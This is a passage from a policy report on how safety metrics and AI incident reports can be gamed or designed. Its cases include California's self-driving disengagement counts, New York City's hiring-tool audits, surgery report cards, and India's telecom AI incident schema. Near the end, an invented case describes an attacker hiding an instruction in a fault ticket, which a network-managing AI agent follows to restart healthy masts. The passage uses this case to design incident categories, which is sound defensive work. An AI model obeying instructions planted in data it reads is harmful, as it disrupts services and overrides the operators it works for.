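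Retiring and releasing old items goes further, because outsiders can eventually check the whole test and recalculate past results. But outsiders have to wait, and if a wrong answer key kept a good product off the market in 2026, a correction in 2028 may come too late for the company. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, which would also stop an organisation from delaying the release of an embarrassing test.

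Outside auditors can look for mistakes sooner. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026. To review a hidden test, an auditor needs the items, the scores for each group, and a record of every attempt and who made it, including unpublished attempts. Epoch AI also creates benchmarks, so somebody else should review those.

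Using new items in every round is the best protection against memorising, but producing them takes a lot of work. Patel and colleagues spent about 11 hours on each problem, so replacing their 205 private problems once a year would take about 2,250 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Software can generate new engineering cases from a template with almost no effort, but a developer can tune to the template. New scans require new patients and, for some cancers, years of follow-up to establish the right diagnosis.

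New items also make it hard to compare one year's scores with the next. If a chatbot scores 90% in 2026 and 93% in 2027, the second test may have been easier. An organisation can carry over some secret items to measure the difference in difficulty, but each reuse gives developers another chance to learn them. A reasonable compromise for AILuminate would be to replace perhaps a quarter of the official prompts each year and publish the retired ones. MIDRC would find this harder. It could instead limit how often a developer may test the same program, and publish the number of attempts beside the result.

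## Published scores that organisations measure themselves

Many published safety figures come from organisations that count their own failures. Besides fitting its system to known test items, a company can improve such a figure by changing what it counts, choosing easier work or staying out of the count. California's reports on self-driving tests and New York City's audits of hiring software made all three possible.

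### Counting takeovers in California

For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their "disengagements" every year. According to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a disengagement happened when the car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The company had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road and report the miles each car drove.

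These reports therefore included the mileage that the federal crash file lacks. Journalists divided miles by disengagements to rank the companies. In the 2018 results, Waymo came first at about 11,000 miles per disengagement, while Apple was near the bottom at 1.1. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the figures as evidence that the cars still needed human drivers.

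The companies counted different things, because the word "required" left them to decide which takeovers mattered. Google explained in its first report that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for reasons it considered routine, but it reported 341 disengagements over 14 months. A test driver who sees the car edging towards a cyclist will brake at once, so nobody finds out what the car would have done. Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to predict this.

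Partway through 2018, Apple changed its definition of a reportable takeover. It had been reporting almost every takeover, about one per mile, and then began to count only "important" ones, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Its reported rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles, mostly because of the new definition rather than better cars.

Even the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the old rule as broader than its text. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* claims that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

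### The same drives under two definitions

Orrin Cabs, the invented taxi company, tests its cars for 20,000 miles, and its drivers take control 100 times. Under the broad definition, the company counts every software fault and every takeover by a driver who doubted the car. Under the narrow one, it counts a driver's takeover only if a simulation predicts a collision.

| What happened | Times | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
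|---|---|---|---|
| The software reported a fault | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The driver took over, and the simulation predicts a collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The driver took over, and the simulation predicts no collision | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| The test ended as planned | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total counted | | 40 | 5 |
| Miles per disengagement | | 500 | 4,000 |

The narrow definition makes the same cars look eight times as good. It also depends on Orrin's own simulator, which may miss the same things as the driving software.

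A company could also improve its score without changing the definition. It could test on quiet suburban roads instead of in a city centre. It could tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous. The rule covered only testing, so miles driven in commercial service under a separate permit did not count.

Some changes in the rankings may also have been luck. In the 2019 results, the Chinese company Baidu overtook Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against Waymo's 13,000. A year earlier, Baidu's figure had been about 200. But Baidu had only six disengagements in roughly 108,000 miles. If disengagements happen at random, that count is compatible with a true average of about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so Baidu may have been worse than Waymo.

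### What California requires now

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules abolish disengagement reports, which the DMV says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out what companies testing these vehicles must report instead. All of these duties except collision reporting begin 120 days after the rules take effect.

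| Report | What the company must include |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably |
| Hard braking | Each time the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car got stuck and needed a person to move it, how long it stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks |
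| Mileage | Each car's miles in autonomous mode, with separate figures for tests with and without a driver |
| Collisions | The full federal crash report |

Under the new rule, companies must report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so Orrin could no longer use its simulator to remove 35 takeovers from the count. It would still have to decide which of those takeovers were responses to a malfunction. If the car steered towards a cyclist without detecting any fault, the old rule would have covered the takeover because safety required it, but under the new rule Orrin might argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

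The braking rule leaves much less to judgement, since a sensor can record whether the car crossed the threshold. Hard braking isn't always bad driving, because a car should brake hard for a child, so the company must report what kind of object triggered the braking, or that the system recognised no object. Repeated hard braking for nothing would clearly indicate a problem. However, a company could program its cars to stay just under the threshold, even when they ought to brake harder.

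Some of the evidence will come from outside the companies. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The public may see less than the DMV does, because companies submit a redacted copy of their data and justify the redactions, and that may be the only copy open to requests under the state's public records law.

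### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

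Few employers posted audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for them from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers also wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | With an audit | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
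| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may be a poor guide to warehouse or restaurant jobs.

Employers could also decide that the law did not cover them. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks use the same software to rank applicants. One interviews only those ranked highest, while the other treats the ranking as one of five equal considerations. Only the first bank needs an audit, though an applicant can't see the difference.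 The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly conclude that the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letter, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Without an audit, nobody can tell whether that protects applicants from a biased tool or deprives them of a fair one. A missing audit may be a violation or a lawful choice, so outsiders can count only the employers that comply. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

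The audits that employers posted looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

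Selective posting can make a mediocre set of tools look good. If 60 of 100 tools have good audits, and employers post half of those but only one in 20 of the 40 bad ones, the public sees 30 good audits and two bad ones. About 94% of the posted audits are good, although only 60% of the tools had good results.

Employers have a financial reason to behave like this. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the posted audit would be evidence in it. McGregor blames a similar fear of lawsuits for the lack of voluntary incident reports.

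### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

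The city had relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. An applicant who never received a notice would also have had little reason to call.

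The department had taken its 32 companies from published lists of the minority of employers that had posted audits. An employer that posted nothing faced no review unless somebody complained, which gives employers another reason not to post audits.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better and check audits more carefully, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first argument is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence.

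Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and more staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors would help find employers that ignore the law, but they could do little about employers that have lawfully avoided being covered by it.

### When inspectors did the measuring

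Evidence from workplace safety suggests that publication can work well when a regulator does the measuring. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. He compared what happened around workplaces fined just above the cutoff with what happened around those fined just below it, which were probably much alike except that they got no press release.

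Johnson found that after a press release, inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The agency would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Injuries fell too, which makes it less likely that employers had merely learned to please inspectors. Johnson's evidence suggests employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

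The inspected company did not define what counted as a violation, and it couldn't withhold a bad result. The study measures the effect of publicising serious violations and naming the company responsible, so it doesn't show that a table of hundreds of ordinary scores would have the same effect.

### When hospitals could choose their patients

Heart surgery shows that outside measurement is not enough. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for bypass operations, which the states calculated themselves and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals could not opt out, but surgeons could still decide whom to operate on.

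For example, a hypothetical hospital operates on 200 ordinary patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very ill patients, of whom 20% die. Without surgery, 35% of the very ill patients would die.

| | Operates on everyone | Refuses the very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 6 of 220 | 2 of 200 |
| Published death rate, before adjustment | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Deaths among refused patients | 0 | 7 |
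| All deaths | 6 | 9 |

The hospital's published record improves even though three more people die. Adjusting the score for how ill patients are should remove the temptation to refuse the very ill, but the adjustment is only as good as the state's data. If the state's formula predicts that 10% of the very ill patients will die and the surgeon can see that the real risk is 20%, refusing them still improves the adjusted score.

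Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* by comparing elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the scores were published. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so a hospital couldn't improve the result by turning patients away.

After publication, bypass surgery went to healthier patients than before. Their hospital spending in the previous year, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4–5% relative to other states. The share of heart attack patients who had the operation rose by somewhat under one percentage point, but the extra surgery went mainly to healthier people. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but overall, costs rose and outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients.

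Peterson and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling*. They found that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly patients fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally, and saw no sign that patients had lost access to surgery. Better surgery may explain much of that fall, but the death rate among people who had surgery also falls when surgeons avoid difficult cases, so it can't show how much of the fall came from better surgery. Dranove and colleagues' approach is more convincing on this point, though their data end in 1994 and hospitals may have adapted since.

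### Why the results differed

| | California's old reports | New York's hiring audits | Workplace press releases | Surgery report cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The company | An auditor whom the employer pays | Government inspectors | The state, using hospitals' records |
| Is the definition fixed? | No | The formula is, but its coverage isn't | Yes | Yes |
| Is staying out visible? | Not for miles outside the tests | No | Employers can't opt out of an inspection | Not for patients whom surgeons refuse |
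| Does the score allow for difficulty? | No | No | Less necessary, since the same rules apply to similar workplaces | Yes, but incompletely |

Four cases can't show how much each feature matters, and the workplace case differs from the others in more ways than the table lists. But the cases do suggest that a regulator should ask what an organisation can still choose after the rules have fixed the definition. For example, surgeons could choose their patients, and a company testing cars can choose its roads. California's new mileage reports don't break the total down by type of road, so a company that moves its tests to easier streets could still appear to improve. Adding that breakdown would make the comparison fairer, although a busy junction and a quiet one may be on the same type of road.

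The most useful change New York City could make would be to require every large employer that hires there to declare whether it uses a covered tool, uses a tool it considers exempt, or uses none. The EU's register will do something similar for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. A false declaration would be easier to punish than silence. Inspectors could also pick employers at random from those that claim an exemption and ask to see how they choose whom to interview.

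## A sector database planned in advance: telecommunications in India

India has adopted a standard format for recording AI failures in telecommunications but doesn't yet require anyone to file the records, so it can still decide who may read them before they are filed. Avinash Agarwal, an official in the Department of Telecommunications, and Manisha Nene of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology set out the idea in two papers, writing in a personal capacity.

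### Failures that general databases miss

Some mobile masts can aim their signal at particular phones, and AI can control where they aim it. Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, use an example from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group. A developer trains such a system on data from people along one diagonal path across an area, then tests it on more data from the same path. The system passes, but everyone away from the path may get worse service. Those customers would notice only a slow connection, and journalists would have no event to report.

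Indian reporting rules would not cover the failure either. Operators must report security incidents within six hours, and a separate law covers breaches of personal data, but the failure is neither. Agarwal and Nene add that it would fall below the EU AI Act's threshold for a serious incident.

Even when a general database records a failure, the entry may lack the details an engineer needs. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and found that neither had a field for the software's version, the severity of the incident or its cause. The AI Incident Database also lacked fields for the sector and the product's purpose. The AIAAIC Repository had no field for the people affected, and it showed its data on harm only to premium members.

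### The proposed record

The schema, or list of fields, has 30 entries. They include the date, place, product and version, the companies that developed and deployed it, and eight kinds of harm. For telecommunications and other digital infrastructure, Agarwal and Nene add a fixed set of options:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | Network disruption, degraded service, security breach, AI mismanagement, operational failure, failed predictive maintenance |
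| Affected system | Core network, edge or access network, data transmission, cloud, connected devices, physical infrastructure |
| Severity | Critical, high, moderate, low |
| Cause | AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability, human-related AI error |
| Harm | Physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal, human rights |

The list of causes has no separate option for biased models or "drift", in which a model gets worse as conditions change, although these are the policy paper's main examples. The antenna system would probably go under "human-related AI error", which includes design flaws. The schema also has no field for logs or for the remedy, so a second operator could learn what went wrong but not what fixed it.

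Under the policy paper's plan, operators would have to report high-risk incidents, while customers and equipment makers could report voluntarily. The reports would go to an existing body, either the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which sets technical standards, or the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). That body would keep an anonymised database for oversight and research, and could fine operators that failed to comply.

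In return, operators might get protection from liability for reports made in good faith, favourable treatment from regulators, and access to anonymised findings from the whole industry. The liability protection is probably worth the most to them. Access to the findings is an incentive only if operators that don't report can't see them, so offering it as a reward conflicts with publishing the findings.

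The two papers also conflict over who stays anonymous. The schema redacts only four fields, all about whoever submitted the report, and leaves the name of the company that deployed the AI public. The policy paper calls for protecting the identity of reporting organisations, so when an operator reports its own failure, its name as the deployer would have to be hidden as well.

### What India has adopted

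TEC, where Agarwal worked when he co-wrote the schema, took it up quickly. By June 2025 it had drafted a standard for recording AI failures, according to *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025). Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists fields from the draft, such as cause, location and severity, that all have counterparts in the schema. TEC had released the finished standard by December (Bansal, 2025, *India’s Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*). In April 2026 the government gave it official status through a gazette notice (Telecommunication Engineering Centre, 2026). The notice names the standard but doesn't create a database or require anyone to report incidents.

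TRAI may require operators to report AI incidents. On 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026). Under the draft, operators would be responsible for failures of the AI they use, even if they bought it from a vendor (Hindustan Times, *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator*, 2026). They would also have to report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI (Business Standard, *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos*, 2026).

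The draft seems to draw on the policy paper. It uses the same four grades of severity, and the two documents contain nearly identical warnings about "unintended model behavior such as model drift, and adversarial attacks". TRAI took comments until 27 November and had not yet set deadlines for reporting (Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*). TRAI promises a "prescribed format", and TEC's standard is the obvious candidate. Press accounts of the draft mention reports to the regulator but no public database.

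If TRAI defines the grades as Agarwal and Nene do, the reporting duty might not cover the failures they most wanted to catch. Their schema rates "partial service degradation" as moderate and "major service degradation" as high, and operators would not have to report moderate incidents. An operator whose antennas served villages badly could label the problem moderate and not report it. TRAI could prevent this with a numerical threshold, such as a given fall in speed for a given number of customers.

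Agarwal is also an editor of a similar format for cable networks at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. That format, *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*, was still under study in January 2026. If other countries adopt these formats, they will also have to decide who sees each field.

### Who could see each field

Agarwal and Nene leave disclosure rules to the agency that runs the database. The design below is an illustration and not part of their proposal. Eight of its ten fields correspond to entries in their schema, and logs and remedy are additions.

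In a hypothetical case, Lehar Mobile installs a new version of its antenna software in March 2028. The vendor trained it mostly on data from phones along a highway, so 60,000 customers in nearby villages have poor service for nine days. Fourteen emergency calls fail, and an ambulance reaches one man 40 minutes late. Lehar grades the incident as high and reports it. TRAI closes the case when it finishes investigating or after 12 months, whichever comes first.

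| Field | Public at first | Approved researchers | Regulator | When the public sees more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | First quarter of 2028 | March 2028 | 3 March, 2.10 am, to 12 March | Exact dates when the case closes |
| Region | Nothing | Maharashtra | Every affected mast | State when the case closes |
| Operator | Nothing | A code | Lehar Mobile | Name when the case closes |
| System type | Network management | Antenna control | Antenna control, with settings | "Antenna control" when the case closes |
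| Cause | Human-related AI error | Training data mostly from a highway | Full investigation | One-sentence finding when the case closes |
| Harm | Degraded service, physical harm | 14 failed emergency calls, one late ambulance | Record of each call | Totals when the case closes |
| Affected people | 10,000 to 100,000 customers | 60,000 customers | Customers per mast, and the patient's name | 60,000 when the case closes; the name never |
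| Logs | Nothing | Extracts without phone numbers, on a secure computer | Complete logs | Never |
| Model details | Nothing | Vendor, version and a description of the training data | The same, with access to the model | Vendor and version after a fix, or after 90 days |
| Remedy | Earlier version restored | Test results before and after | Full repair record | Test results when the case closes |

Naming the operator departs from the policy paper's aim of protecting those who report incidents, but Lehar was required to report this one, and its customers need the name to claim compensation. For voluntary reports, the operator's name could stay out of the public version permanently. The employee who filed the report should stay anonymous in either case.

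Other operators need faster access than the table gives the public. Equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson are building AI into networks, and several operators may run the same product. TRAI should immediately tell those operators the affected version and the fault, under a duty of confidence. Their customers could lose emergency calls too, so TRAI should share this even though Lehar might dislike helping its rivals.

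### The price of detail

In the table, approved researchers see the state and month, while the public at first sees only the quarter, because a few harmless-looking fields can together single out an incident. Suppose the database receives 200 incidents a year, spread evenly at random over 10 regions, 12 months and 5 types of fault. That makes 600 possible combinations, and the chance that a given incident is the only one with its combination is (1 − 1/600)^199, or about 72%.

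| What the database publishes | Cells | Average incidents per cell | Incidents alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, month and fault type | 600 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Region, quarter and fault type | 200 | 1 | 37% |
| Month and fault type | 60 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Quarter and fault type | 20 | 10 | Almost none |

Leaving out the date and place isn't enough to prevent identification if the other categories are finely divided. Agarwal and Nene's options for incident type, affected system, severity and cause already make 576 combinations (6 × 6 × 4 × 4).

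To identify an incident that is alone in its cell, a reader still needs outside information, such as a news report of an outage, as journalists did when they matched redacted crash records. A large outage usually makes the news, so coarse dates would do little to hide it. Coarse dates better protect smaller incidents, which are more likely to come from voluntary reports.

Averages can also hide rare faults. If one fault type has only four incidents a year, each has a 42% chance of being the only one in its quarter. The agency could withhold any cell with fewer than five incidents, but if it also publishes a yearly total, readers may be able to recover the missing number by subtraction. Operators can also subtract their own incidents from a published count. If two companies account for all ten incidents in a cell, the one that had six knows that its rival had four.

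Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file reports to expose a competitor. Under the five-incident rule, a rival could submit four false reports of a rare fault. If the cell then appeared with a count of five, the rival would know that exactly one was genuine. Checking reports before counting them would make this harder. Requiring every published cell to include incidents from at least three operators would also help, although it would leave many cells blank in a market with few operators.

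### Coarse categories for incidents with AI agents

Free text can identify an incident more easily than any category can, so for attacks on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest standard reports that contain no narratives, only categories broad enough for many incidents to share. The amount of detail could depend on whether the report is for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident, or a court.

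This would protect operators and the people involved, but two incidents with the same public record may need different repairs. In both invented cases below, an AI agent that manages a mobile network restarts healthy masts and cuts off calls.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Third quarter; AI agent; manipulated input; network disruption; high severity | The same |
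| What happened | An attacker hid an instruction in a fault ticket, and the agent followed it | An attacker altered a monitoring tool so that it listed healthy masts as broken |
| Useful repair | Stop an agent that reads tickets from restarting masts | Check the tool's readings against a second source |

An engineer at a third operator would learn from the public records that attackers were manipulating network agents, and perhaps how often. That might justify a larger security budget, but the engineer still wouldn't know what to change. The details that distinguish the two cases are on Pustozerova and colleagues' own list of what to record: the data an agent read, the tools it used, the replies it received and the permissions it had. The proposal therefore depends on giving the fuller records to engineers who can use them, not only to regulators and courts.

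Splitting "manipulated input" into "hidden instruction" and "altered tool" would distinguish these cases. If the incidents divided evenly, it would also cut the average number of incidents per cell from ten to five. The agency could accept smaller cells to record common and important differences, but it can't create a category for a failure nobody has foreseen. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every component works as expected and the harm comes from how they interact. A reporter could describe such a failure in a narrative the first time it happens, but would probably have to mark it "other" on a form.

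There is still a good reason not to publish the full narrative. An attacker might target an operator because it has to report, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. NASA removes names from pilots' reports, but doing the same would protect a telecommunications company less well if the database received only 200 incidents a year and few were alike.

The agency could instead publish the coarse record with a lesson in its own words, such as "An agent that reads fault tickets should not have permission to restart masts." Readers could not check whether the lesson followed from the incident, so approved researchers should be able to compare a sample of lessons with the full reports and publish how many they disagreed with.
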